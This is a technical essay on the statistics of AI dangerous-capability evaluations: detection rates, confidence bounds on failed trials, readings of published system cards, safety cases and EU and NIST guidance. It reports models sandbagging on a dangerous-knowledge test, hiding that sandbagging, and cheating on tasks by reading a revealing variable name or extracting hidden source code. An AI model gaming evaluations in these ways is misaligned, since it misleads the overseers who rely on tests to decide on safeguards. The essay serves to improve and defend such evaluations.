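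A search for a rare capability may also lack feedback to guide it. In the clinical audit, the system got some answers right and some wrong in most categories, and that contrast guided the search. If every attempt at a network takeover fails, all methods look equally bad. The evaluator could score partial progress instead, but this might steer the search away from unexpected routes such as Heron's stored password. Trying a new method can also take weeks of engineering, while each observation in the clinical audit required only one more annotation.

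### When a failed search is evidence

A search does not have to be certain of success for its failure to count as evidence. It has to be much more likely to succeed on a dangerous system than on an acceptable one. Let D be the probability that a search succeeds on a system with the capability, which is its detection rate, and F the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable system. In Kaur's analysis, n independent failed searches multiply the odds that the system is dangerous by

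[(1 − D) / (1 − F)]^n.

The table returns to Kaur's two hypothetical red-team campaigns, which have the same detection rate but succeed on acceptable systems at very different rates.

| | D = 90%, F = 10% | D = 90%, F = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger after one failed search | divided by 9 | divided by 1.5 |
| Odds of danger after five failed searches | divided by about 59,000 | divided by 7.6 |
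| Chance that an acceptable system withstands five searches | 59% | 0.008% |

If the system was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable before testing, one failure of the more selective search lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 10%, while one failure of the other lowers it only to 40%. A developer who reports only how often its red team breaks dangerous systems would give both searches the same score.

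Both searches miss 10% of dangerous systems, so they prevent false clearance equally well. But the unselective search is useless because it also flags nearly every acceptable system.

A search's false-alarm rate depends on which success rate counts as acceptable. A search that makes 22 independent attempts, and succeeds if any of them works, detects 90% of systems with a 10% success rate per attempt. It also flags 85% of systems with a rate of 8.3%, but only 10% of those with a rate of 0.5%. If the search fails, that is good evidence against a 10% rate when the alternative is 0.5%, but very weak evidence when the alternative is 8.3%.

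The evaluator can keep the probability of false clearance within α by reusing the zero-success formula with the detection rate D in place of p0. At α = 5%, clearance requires two failed searches if D is 90%, five if it is 50% and 29 if it is 10%.

These numbers hold only if the searches fail independently. Kaur wants each search to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Even that may not be enough if all the operators think alike. If each search misses 10% of dangerous systems because those systems respond only to an idea that no team has had, the probability of false clearance stays at 10% however many teams try. Petrov and Volkov recommend open contests with prizes, which may help because they attract people with different ideas. Theirs cost $7,500 in prizes.

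### Measuring the detection rate

To measure D, the evaluator gives a search team a model known to have the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. The team does not know which method elicits the capability, and the evaluator records whether it finds one that does. If the team succeeds on ten out of ten different controls, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 74%. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes out of 29, for the same reason that ruling out a 10% success rate takes 29 failures, but few dangerous capabilities have that many known examples.

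Old evaluations can serve as a rough substitute. Later work on InterCode-CTF showed that GPT-4o could solve 92% of the tasks. The original search solved at most 40%, so it had found no more than about 43% of the solvable tasks. In the second hacking contest, the best agent showed that AI could solve at least 20 challenges, and each of the other three agents solved at most a quarter of those.

The detection rate also depends on how far a system is above the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this with a single scale of danger, y, and a function r(y) for how sensitive the available tests are at each level. If a system's true level is y_t and the threshold is y*, the probability of detecting that it has crossed the threshold is

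1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

If sensitivity is constant at one per unit, tests detect a system one unit above the threshold 63% of the time and a system three units above it 95% of the time. They never detect a system exactly at the threshold. Bova and colleagues warn that real sensitivities are hard to estimate, but the model gives a reason to choose controls only slightly above the threshold, because a highly capable control would make the search look better than it is.

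F is harder to measure than D because it requires systems known to lack the capability, and proving that a system lacks it is the original problem. Old, weak models qualify but are too easy to tell apart from dangerous ones. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on F. This is cautious because it understates the evidence that a failed search provides.

Positive controls are also biased in a way that adding more of them would not fix. Evaluators know that a model has a capability because somebody elicited it, so the controls leave out the models whose capabilities are hardest to elicit. A system may also perform below its ability when tested, and more trials of the same kind do not correct this. Evaluators might estimate D better by retesting previously cleared models whenever a new elicitation method appears and counting how many cross the threshold.

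## What published dangerous-capability evaluations support

AI laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how often their tests detect it. The system card that accompanies a new model usually contains a score and a verdict, and sometimes a threshold. A reader can often convert the scores back into counts of successes and failures and work out what those counts prove.

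### Thresholds that developers say they have not reached

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, places Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement or Critical in biology, a level that covers helping an expert develop a novel threat.

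The second of those verdicts held for only one release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Both models stayed at High in biology.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is roughly the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns new ones. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It was more confident about automated AI research. In a later card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

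OpenAI gives the number of tasks for most of its tests. It reports 95% intervals for its jailbreak scores, but the text of its capability assessment gives no intervals and no rule for when a test ends. It also often omits the number of attempts. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about failed laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.36%. That is about 44.7 questions, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit.

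The pass criterion also varies. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks, Astra solved nine at least once but succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

### Bounds from three published results

The table gives the exact one-sided 95% upper bound for one result from each of OpenAI's three areas. The bounds assume that the tasks are independent and randomly sampled from tasks of the same kind. They apply only to the elicitation method the testers used.

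| Test | Model | Successes | Threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the protein that binds (biology) | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 492 | 30% | 0.6% |
| "Elite" hacking challenges (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | none stated | 35% |
| Debugging research experiments (AI self-improvement) | GPT-6 Astra | 32 of 41 | exists, but value not stated | 88% |

In the biology test, OpenAI gave Astra five candidate proteins for each of 492 spots on 43 target proteins. All five were designed to attach to the same spot, but only one did, and Astra was not told how many to expect. Even if all the spots on one protein always gave the same result, the 43 independent failures would put the bound at 6.7%. Nine independent failures would have been enough to rule out the 30% threshold.

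But a score of zero is suspiciously low. A model that picked one candidate at random each time would be right about 98 times in 492. If it picked a random combination of candidates and got credit only for an exact match, it would be right about 16 times, and the chance of scoring zero would be about one in ten million. Astra may have predicted that none of the candidates would bind, which is a sensible guess because such proteins are rare. In that case, it would score zero whether or not it could identify the best candidate.

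OpenAI does not explain the zero, but it has retired the test because of a separate flaw. Some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that exactly one answer was right. That flaw would raise scores, so it cannot explain the zero.

The verdict on Critical biology now depends on four other tests, none of which is scored pass or fail. In one, Astra predicts how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. If the variants are independent, the upper bound on the correlation is about 0.57. That bound accounts for chance in the choice of variants but not for variation between attempts, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts Astra made. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the other three tests, and it consulted 14 outside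 experts on them.

The cybersecurity result comes from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. With only seven challenges, no result could have given a bound below 35%.

OpenAI did not use this result to clear Astra. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent. Its experts then watched Astra break into a widely used browser without human guidance. The first working attack took 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They found that the browser version under attack lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the browser's official release in another 12 hours.

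OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published only eight weeks before Astra's card, placed Sol at High in cybersecurity. On a set of 22 targets similar to software OpenAI uses internally, Sol broke into one and Astra into ten. A wide margin for one model may therefore be weak evidence about the next.

The debugging test consists of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Astra's 78% was below its threshold for High but does not state the threshold. The upper bound on Astra's success rate is 88%, which rules out a rate of 90%. If the threshold were 85%, a model exactly at the threshold would score 78% or less about 15% of the time. If the threshold were 80%, such a model would do so 44% of the time.

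Distinguishing a true rate of 78% from one of 85% would take about 250 independent bugs, with α at 5% and β at 10%. OpenAI also used four other tests in this area, but the text gives no threshold for any of them. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High. This suggests that the margin was narrow, but it does not prove the September verdict wrong, because GPT-6.2 is a newer model.

### What outside audits found

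In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published test results without explaining why those results implied safety, or what result would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI now partly addresses this complaint for its biology tests, because its system card gives a threshold for each test and explains how OpenAI chose it. The complaint still applies to OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement.

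If a developer used the seven hacking challenges to claim that a model lacked the capability, the claim would rest on the kind of undersized sample that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticise. The protein test had plenty of tasks but may not have measured the relevant capability.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. A developer that clears a model only if it tests below the threshold for every capability does not need this correction, but OpenAI assesses its three areas separately and matches safeguards to each. Without the correction, a model exactly at the threshold in all three would have about a 14% chance of at least one false clearance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by three, which raises the minimum number of straight failures needed to clear a model at a 10% threshold from 29 to 39.

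Kaur audited eight public test suites, most of which measure whether a model gives harmful answers, not whether it has a dangerous capability. For two hypothetical models that give harmful answers to 1% and 0.5% of prompts, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

The suites are better at putting an upper limit on a single model's rate of harmful answers. Seven of the eight have enough prompts to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence if every answer is harmless, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts. Kaur still rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, since they work for common harms.

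These calculations don't show whether the prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack prompts to check them against.

Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures by developers. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no disclosure reported how strongly the trials depended on each other. In Anthropic's card for Claude 2, for example, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.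 If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses.

The GPT-6 Astra card is more informative because readers can recover counts for several of its capability tests, but it provides little information about dependence between tasks.

### When a wide margin is enough

Developers can fairly reply that they do not base a verdict on one success rate. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research, noted that progress was on the expected trend, and cited consistent results from outside testing by METR. If a model is far from being able to do a researcher's job, a narrower confidence interval on one benchmark would add little.

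In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the result was so far below the threshold that no reasonable choice of statistical method would change the conclusion. Astra designed DNA sequences to attract particular proteins, and each design was compared with one from Ledidi, a free program. Astra won 62 of 550 comparisons, or 11%, against a threshold of 90%. If the comparisons are independent, the upper confidence bound on its win rate is 13.7%. The test used 11 proteins with 50 comparisons each, and even if each protein counts as a single trial, the bound is at most 47%.

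Stronger elicitation probably would not bring Astra up to the threshold either. In the test of exploiting buffer-overflow flaws, new agent software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 percentage points. The same gain would take Astra to 77%, still below the threshold. On the protein-binding test, it would take the score far past 30%, even though 0 of 492 is statistically the stronger result. A margin therefore has to be wide compared with both sampling error and plausible gains from elicitation.

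A wide margin does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI has also retired the DNA test, because another AI model judged the designs and nobody checked in a laboratory whether they worked.

On ProtocolQA, whether Astra's result rules out the 54% threshold depends on the choice of confidence bound. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model, which raises Astra's score to 45.4%. If the 108 questions are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 53.7%, just below the threshold, but the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 55.2%, which is above it.

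The threshold is also uncertain. It is the score that 80% of experts would fall below, but it was estimated from only 19 scientists, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between their 12th-lowest score and their highest. Settling the comparison would require larger samples of both questions and experts. OpenAI did not have to settle it, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on three other tests and OpenAI treated it as High.

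Scoring rules can matter more than sampling error. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes, against a threshold of 80%. Similarly, METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Before claiming that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator should check whether the claim still holds when refusals and suspected cheating both count as successes.

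A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Astra could also hide the sandbagging when told to, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. A 16-point drop could lower a debugging rate of 94% to the observed 78%, but it would explain little of the gap on the DNA test. A model might also underperform by more than 16 points.

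Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they can fail for different reasons. If a benchmark, an outside test and an expert review all used the same poorly elicited model, the three together could be little better than one alone.

Expert judgement is hard to express as a number of trials. If three experts each fail to get useful help from a model, the formula for repeated failure gives an upper bound of 63% on its success rate, which is almost no evidence. But the experts can see why the model failed and how far it was from succeeding. A model that proposes impossible experiments is further from the threshold than one that makes a single mistake in a long plan. This is a good reason to trust experts when a model fails badly. When it fails only slightly, they may disagree, and a developer needs more experts.

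### How testing stops in practice

No developer or government body appears to have published a dangerous-capability verdict based on a formal sequential test. AISI has built a stopping rule into optstop, but that rule is designed to give a precise estimate, not to limit the chance of clearing a model that has the dangerous capability.

Outside testers often work to a deadline. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit research group, assessed the model's biological capabilities. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in capability. AISI examined how easily GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, but had too little time to complete the part of its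 evaluation that used agents.

A deadline set in advance does not bias the results, though it may leave too few trials to support a claim. Changing the elicitation method or the set of tests after seeing the results can raise the risk of error, just as stopping when the results look favorable does.

One safeguard against selective reporting is to decide beforehand which tests count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations it used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers, but it prevents selective reporting only if OpenAI made the division before it saw the scores. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one exploratory test, in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. The test has only 21 experimental results, from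 seven academics. Even 21 independent failures would leave an upper bound of 13% on the success rate, so treating this test as exploratory seems right.

Formal stopping rules would have saved the most trials where OpenAI's margins were widest. Nine straight failures on different proteins would have ruled out the 30% threshold in the protein-binding test, and two straight losses on different proteins would have ruled out 90% in the DNA test. In the debugging test, Wald's sequential test would need about 140 bugs on average to distinguish 78% from 85%, over three times as many as OpenAI had.

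Even a sequential test of the browser attack would take a lot of computing time. Astra needed 41 hours to break into the official release. Ruling out a 10% success rate for a similar attack by another model would take at least 29 failed attempts. If each ran for 41 hours, they would take about 1,200 hours in total, with up to 64 copies of the model working on each attempt.

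## What a defensible guarantee has to state

If a model fails 29 browser attacks in a row, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate on such attacks is below 10%. The developer usually wants to make the broader claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. That claim requires four more premises, and running more trials doesn't support any of them.

### From failed trials to a missing capability

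| Premise | What supports it | Can it carry a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| The bound on the success rate holds | Independent trials and a stopping rule fixed in advance | Yes, α |
| The tasks represent the threat | Random draws from a defined set of tasks, and expert judgement that the set resembles real attacks | Only the random draws |
| Elicitation came close to the best an attacker could manage | Trying the same search on models known to have the capability | Partly, as a detection rate |
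| Below the threshold, serious harm is unlikely | A model of who would attack, how often and with what result | Roughly |
| The conclusion lasts until the next test | Past rates of improvement, and limits on changes to the system | Roughly, as a forecast |

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out a similar chain for cyberattacks. A safety case, already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer first divides cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target, then focuses on the easiest ones, because a system that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. Experts or baseline experiments link each risk model to a set of hacking puzzles, and the developer tests the system on those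 puzzles.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the puzzles can stand in for real attacks only if success on them is necessary for success in a real attack. Heron's stored password breaks this condition, since an agent that fails every test of gaining administrator rights could still take over the network. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the condition for human attackers, if the evaluators understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might use routes no human would think of.

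The AI Security Institute considers its template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. If a puzzle set slightly misrepresents real attacks, the error hardly matters for a system that solves almost none of the puzzles, but it can change the conclusion for a system just below the threshold.

Extra trials reduce only the sampling error. Suppose an evaluator's elicitation method reveals none of the capability in 10% of the systems that would reach a 1% threshold with the best method. The evaluator will clear all of those systems however many trials it runs, and it will also clear some of the others by chance.

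| Clean trials required | α | Chance of clearing a system at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 459 | 1% | 10.9% |
| 688 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

After the first few hundred trials, the evaluator would do better to spend the money on elicitation.

### How much confidence the whole argument deserves

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an entire argument of this kind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, which offers two ways to combine confidence in separate claims. The product method multiplies the probabilities, assuming the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound that holds however the doubts are related.

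Part of their example concerns whether a developer could take a system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. For illustration, they give 60% confidence that the developer would detect the attack in time, 90% that it would revise the safety case in time, and 80% that it would shut the system down in time. If nothing else can go wrong, the product method gives 43% confidence that all three will happen, and the sum-of-doubts method gives at least 30%.

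For a fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each. With the five premises in the table above, 95% confidence in each would guarantee only 75% overall, and guaranteeing 95% overall would require 99% in each. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that an attacker won't find a better elicitation method.

The sum of doubts must include the probability that a cleared system is dangerous. That probability cannot be calculated from α alone, so an α of 5% does not justify entering 95% for the sampling bound.

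Many safety engineers distrust such totals. In a survey of 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view. Even the creators of Assurance 2.0 caution that the absolute numbers mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as finding where more work would help most. Barrett and colleagues also had language models estimate the probabilities in place of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be consistently wrong.

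A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose that after one clean test, an evaluator is 80% confident that a system lacks a capability. A second test would come out clean 95% of the time if the system lacks it. If the second test uses the same weak elicitation as the first, it might come out clean 90% of the time even if the system has the capability. A clean result then raises confidence only to 81%. If a different team with different tools would miss the capability only 20% of the time, a clean result from that team raises confidence to 95%.

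Premises that rest on judgement need outside review. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers have outsiders look for flaws in a safety case, and mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Barnett and Thiergart would legally require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to independent experts, and would let regulators halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Their own doubts about autonomous systems suggest that this rule could stop a great deal of work. A milder rule is easier to defend, under which a developer who cannot justify an assumption may still publish the test results but may not present them as proof of safety.

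### Testing ten capabilities at once

Suppose a developer tests a system for ten dangerous capabilities, each with a threshold of 1%, and runs 299 trials for each. A system at the threshold for all ten has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of the tests by luck. Whether the developer has to correct for this depends on what the developer claims.

A developer who releases the system only when it passes all ten tests needs no correction for multiple testing, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. A system with a 0.1% success rate for every capability would pass all ten tests only 5% of the time. Running 773 trials per capability and allowing up to three successes in each test raises that chance to about 92%.

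If the developer instead makes a separate decision about each capability, such as leaving out biology safeguards because the system passed the biology test, every false clearance matters. To keep the chance of any false clearance at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides α by ten. Each test then needs 528 clean trials (ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, rounded up) instead of 299, for a total of 5,280.

This is often stricter than necessary. The evaluator can instead consider every possible set of dangerous capabilities, and clear a capability such as cyber only after ruling out every set that includes it (cyber alone, cyber and biology, and so on). Any false clearance requires ruling out the set of capabilities that are actually dangerous, so if each set's test has an α of 5%, the chance of any false clearance is at most 5%.

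Simes' method provides a test for each set. It uses each capability's p-value, the probability that a system at the threshold would produce a record at least as clean. For a set of m capabilities, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and rules out the set if, for any i,

i-th smallest p-value ≤ i × α / m.

Ten p-values of at most 5% rule out every set, so 299 clean trials for each capability are enough to clear all ten separately. If the system succeeds early in one test, the evaluator cannot clear that capability. Ruling out any pair that includes it then requires a p-value of at most 2.5% for the other capability, which takes 368 clean trials.

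| Capabilities not cleared | Clean trials needed for each of the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 408 |
| 4 | 459 |
| 9 | 528 |

The evaluator can start with 299 trials per capability and extend the other tests only if one capability shows a success, as long as a single success always prevents clearance for that capability.

Simes' method requires the ten tests to be independent or to tend to err together in certain ways. E-values don't require this, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they are related. The evaluator can rule out a set once the average winnings from its bets reach $20. If all ten bets reach $20, so does the average for every set. If one bet has lost everything, each of the others must reach $40. For an evaluator who stakes everything on failure, reaching $40 takes 368 clean trials, the same number as with Simes' method.

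Multiplying e-values across capabilities does not show that each capability is below the threshold. After 30 trials without a success for each of ten capabilities, each bet would stand at only $1.35, but the product of all ten would be about $20. If the tests are independent, this is good evidence that at least one capability is below the threshold, but it does not establish this for any particular capability. A system with a 5% success rate on one capability would still fail 30 trials in a row 21% of the time. Multiplication is suitable for separate tests of the same capability, such as when a regulator continues a developer's test with fresh trials.

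### Retesting new versions

A developer whose system fails to pass can adjust it and test it again. If ten successive versions all remain at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is again about 40%. One remedy is to divide α among the versions, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and half as much to each later one. At a 1% threshold, the first version needs 368 clean trials to pass and each later version needs about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 988.

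This seems right when the versions are repeated attempts to get one product approved. For a series of new models, a separate 5% limit on each is more practical, because under the halving rule a developer's hundredth model would need about 7,200 clean trials.

An old version's trials can reduce the number needed for a new version only if the new version is no more capable. Suppose the old version fails all 250 of its trials and the new one fails all 49 of its own. Together, the 299 failures show with 95% confidence that at least one version has a success rate below 1%, but a new version with a 5% success rate would still fail all 49 trials 8% of the time.

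The same problem limits how long a developer can rely on an old test when planning the next model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, and each doubling also doubles the odds of success on a given task, a developer's systems would go from a 0.25% success rate to 1% in about seven months. Bova and colleagues define lag as the amount of AI progress between a system crossing a threshold and a test detecting that it has. To limit lag, they suggest dividing investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

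### What the EU and NIST ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. The code is voluntary. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

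The code covers most of the premises in the table. Developers who sign it agree to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about, and to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would no longer hold. They update their report if such a condition arises or if the model gains new tools, further training or a larger computing budget. For their most capable models, they normally update it at least every six months.

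The code is less specific about statistics. It lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as ways to show that results are sound. But it sets no error rate or minimum number of trials, so a developer could follow it with an α of 5% or 20%.

It also exempts a new model from outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, within a "negligible margin of error". If negligible means five percentage points and both models score near 50%, showing this with α at 5% and β at 10% takes about 1,700 independent tasks per model. Fewer tasks would be needed if both models attempted the same ones.

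*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a model lacks a capability has to state which of the two it bounds. NIST also analyzed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. This method estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than a plain average did, but it required more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

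NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a separate draft guide in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the guide's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment. The guide also notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, because one success does not show that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds unpredictably in 5% of attempts would make a poor product, but if the capability is dangerous, it could still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

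In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the EU and the United States, built on NIST's draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under this guide, evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring, partly because this limits what they can later claim. They should also record every change made during elicitation and how it affected the results. But the guide does not cover agent tests or the interpretation of results, where a claim about network takeovers most needs guidance.

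### A model statement

Egret is a hypothetical cyber agent. Its evaluator is worried about an intruder who can make five attempts to break into a small company before the defenders notice. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance that at least one succeeds, so the threshold is 1% per attempt. Before testing Egret, the evaluator tried the elicitation method on ten other models known to have the capability, and it worked on nine. The test of Egret then produced one success in 574 trials.

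| | Statement the data support | Stronger statement they do not support |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Egret takes over fewer than 1% of networks per attempt | Egret cannot take over networks |
| Task population | Simulated copies of the networks of 5,000 companies with fewer than 250 employees | Company networks in general |
| Elicitation method and budget | Refusals removed by further training; prompts and agent software fixed before the first trial; 50 million tokens per attempt | Any method an attacker might use |
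| Stopping rule | One attempt on a randomly drawn network per trial; bet as if the success rate were 0.2%; clear at $20; do not clear if 1,000 trials pass without reaching it | Not stated |
| Trials | 574, with one success; refusals and suspected cheating would have counted as successes | "Extensive testing" |
| Bound | The test had at most a 5% chance of clearing a system at or above 1% | We are 95% certain that Egret is safe |
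| Assumptions | The 5,000 companies resemble likely targets; attackers have no much better method; Egret did not underperform deliberately; an intruder gets five attempts and does not improve after each failure | None stated |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its tools or its token limit, or elicits a higher success rate | None stated |

Egret's one success refutes the claim that it cannot take over networks, but not the 1% bound, because the evaluator won back the loss from that bet and reached $20.

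Elicitation is the weakest part of the supported statement. The method succeeded on nine of ten known models, which suggests a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% lower bound is only 61%. If the true rate were 61% and the method drew out nothing from the rest, the evaluator would clear as many as 42% of the systems that reach the threshold with a better method. Publishing the result for the ten models lets readers see that the 5% in the statement's bound is only a small part of the possible error. To reduce the rest, the evaluator would need to try the method on more known models and improve it if it missed too many.

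The limit of five attempts applies to a single company, so the accepted 5% risk does not cover an intruder who can move on to other companies.
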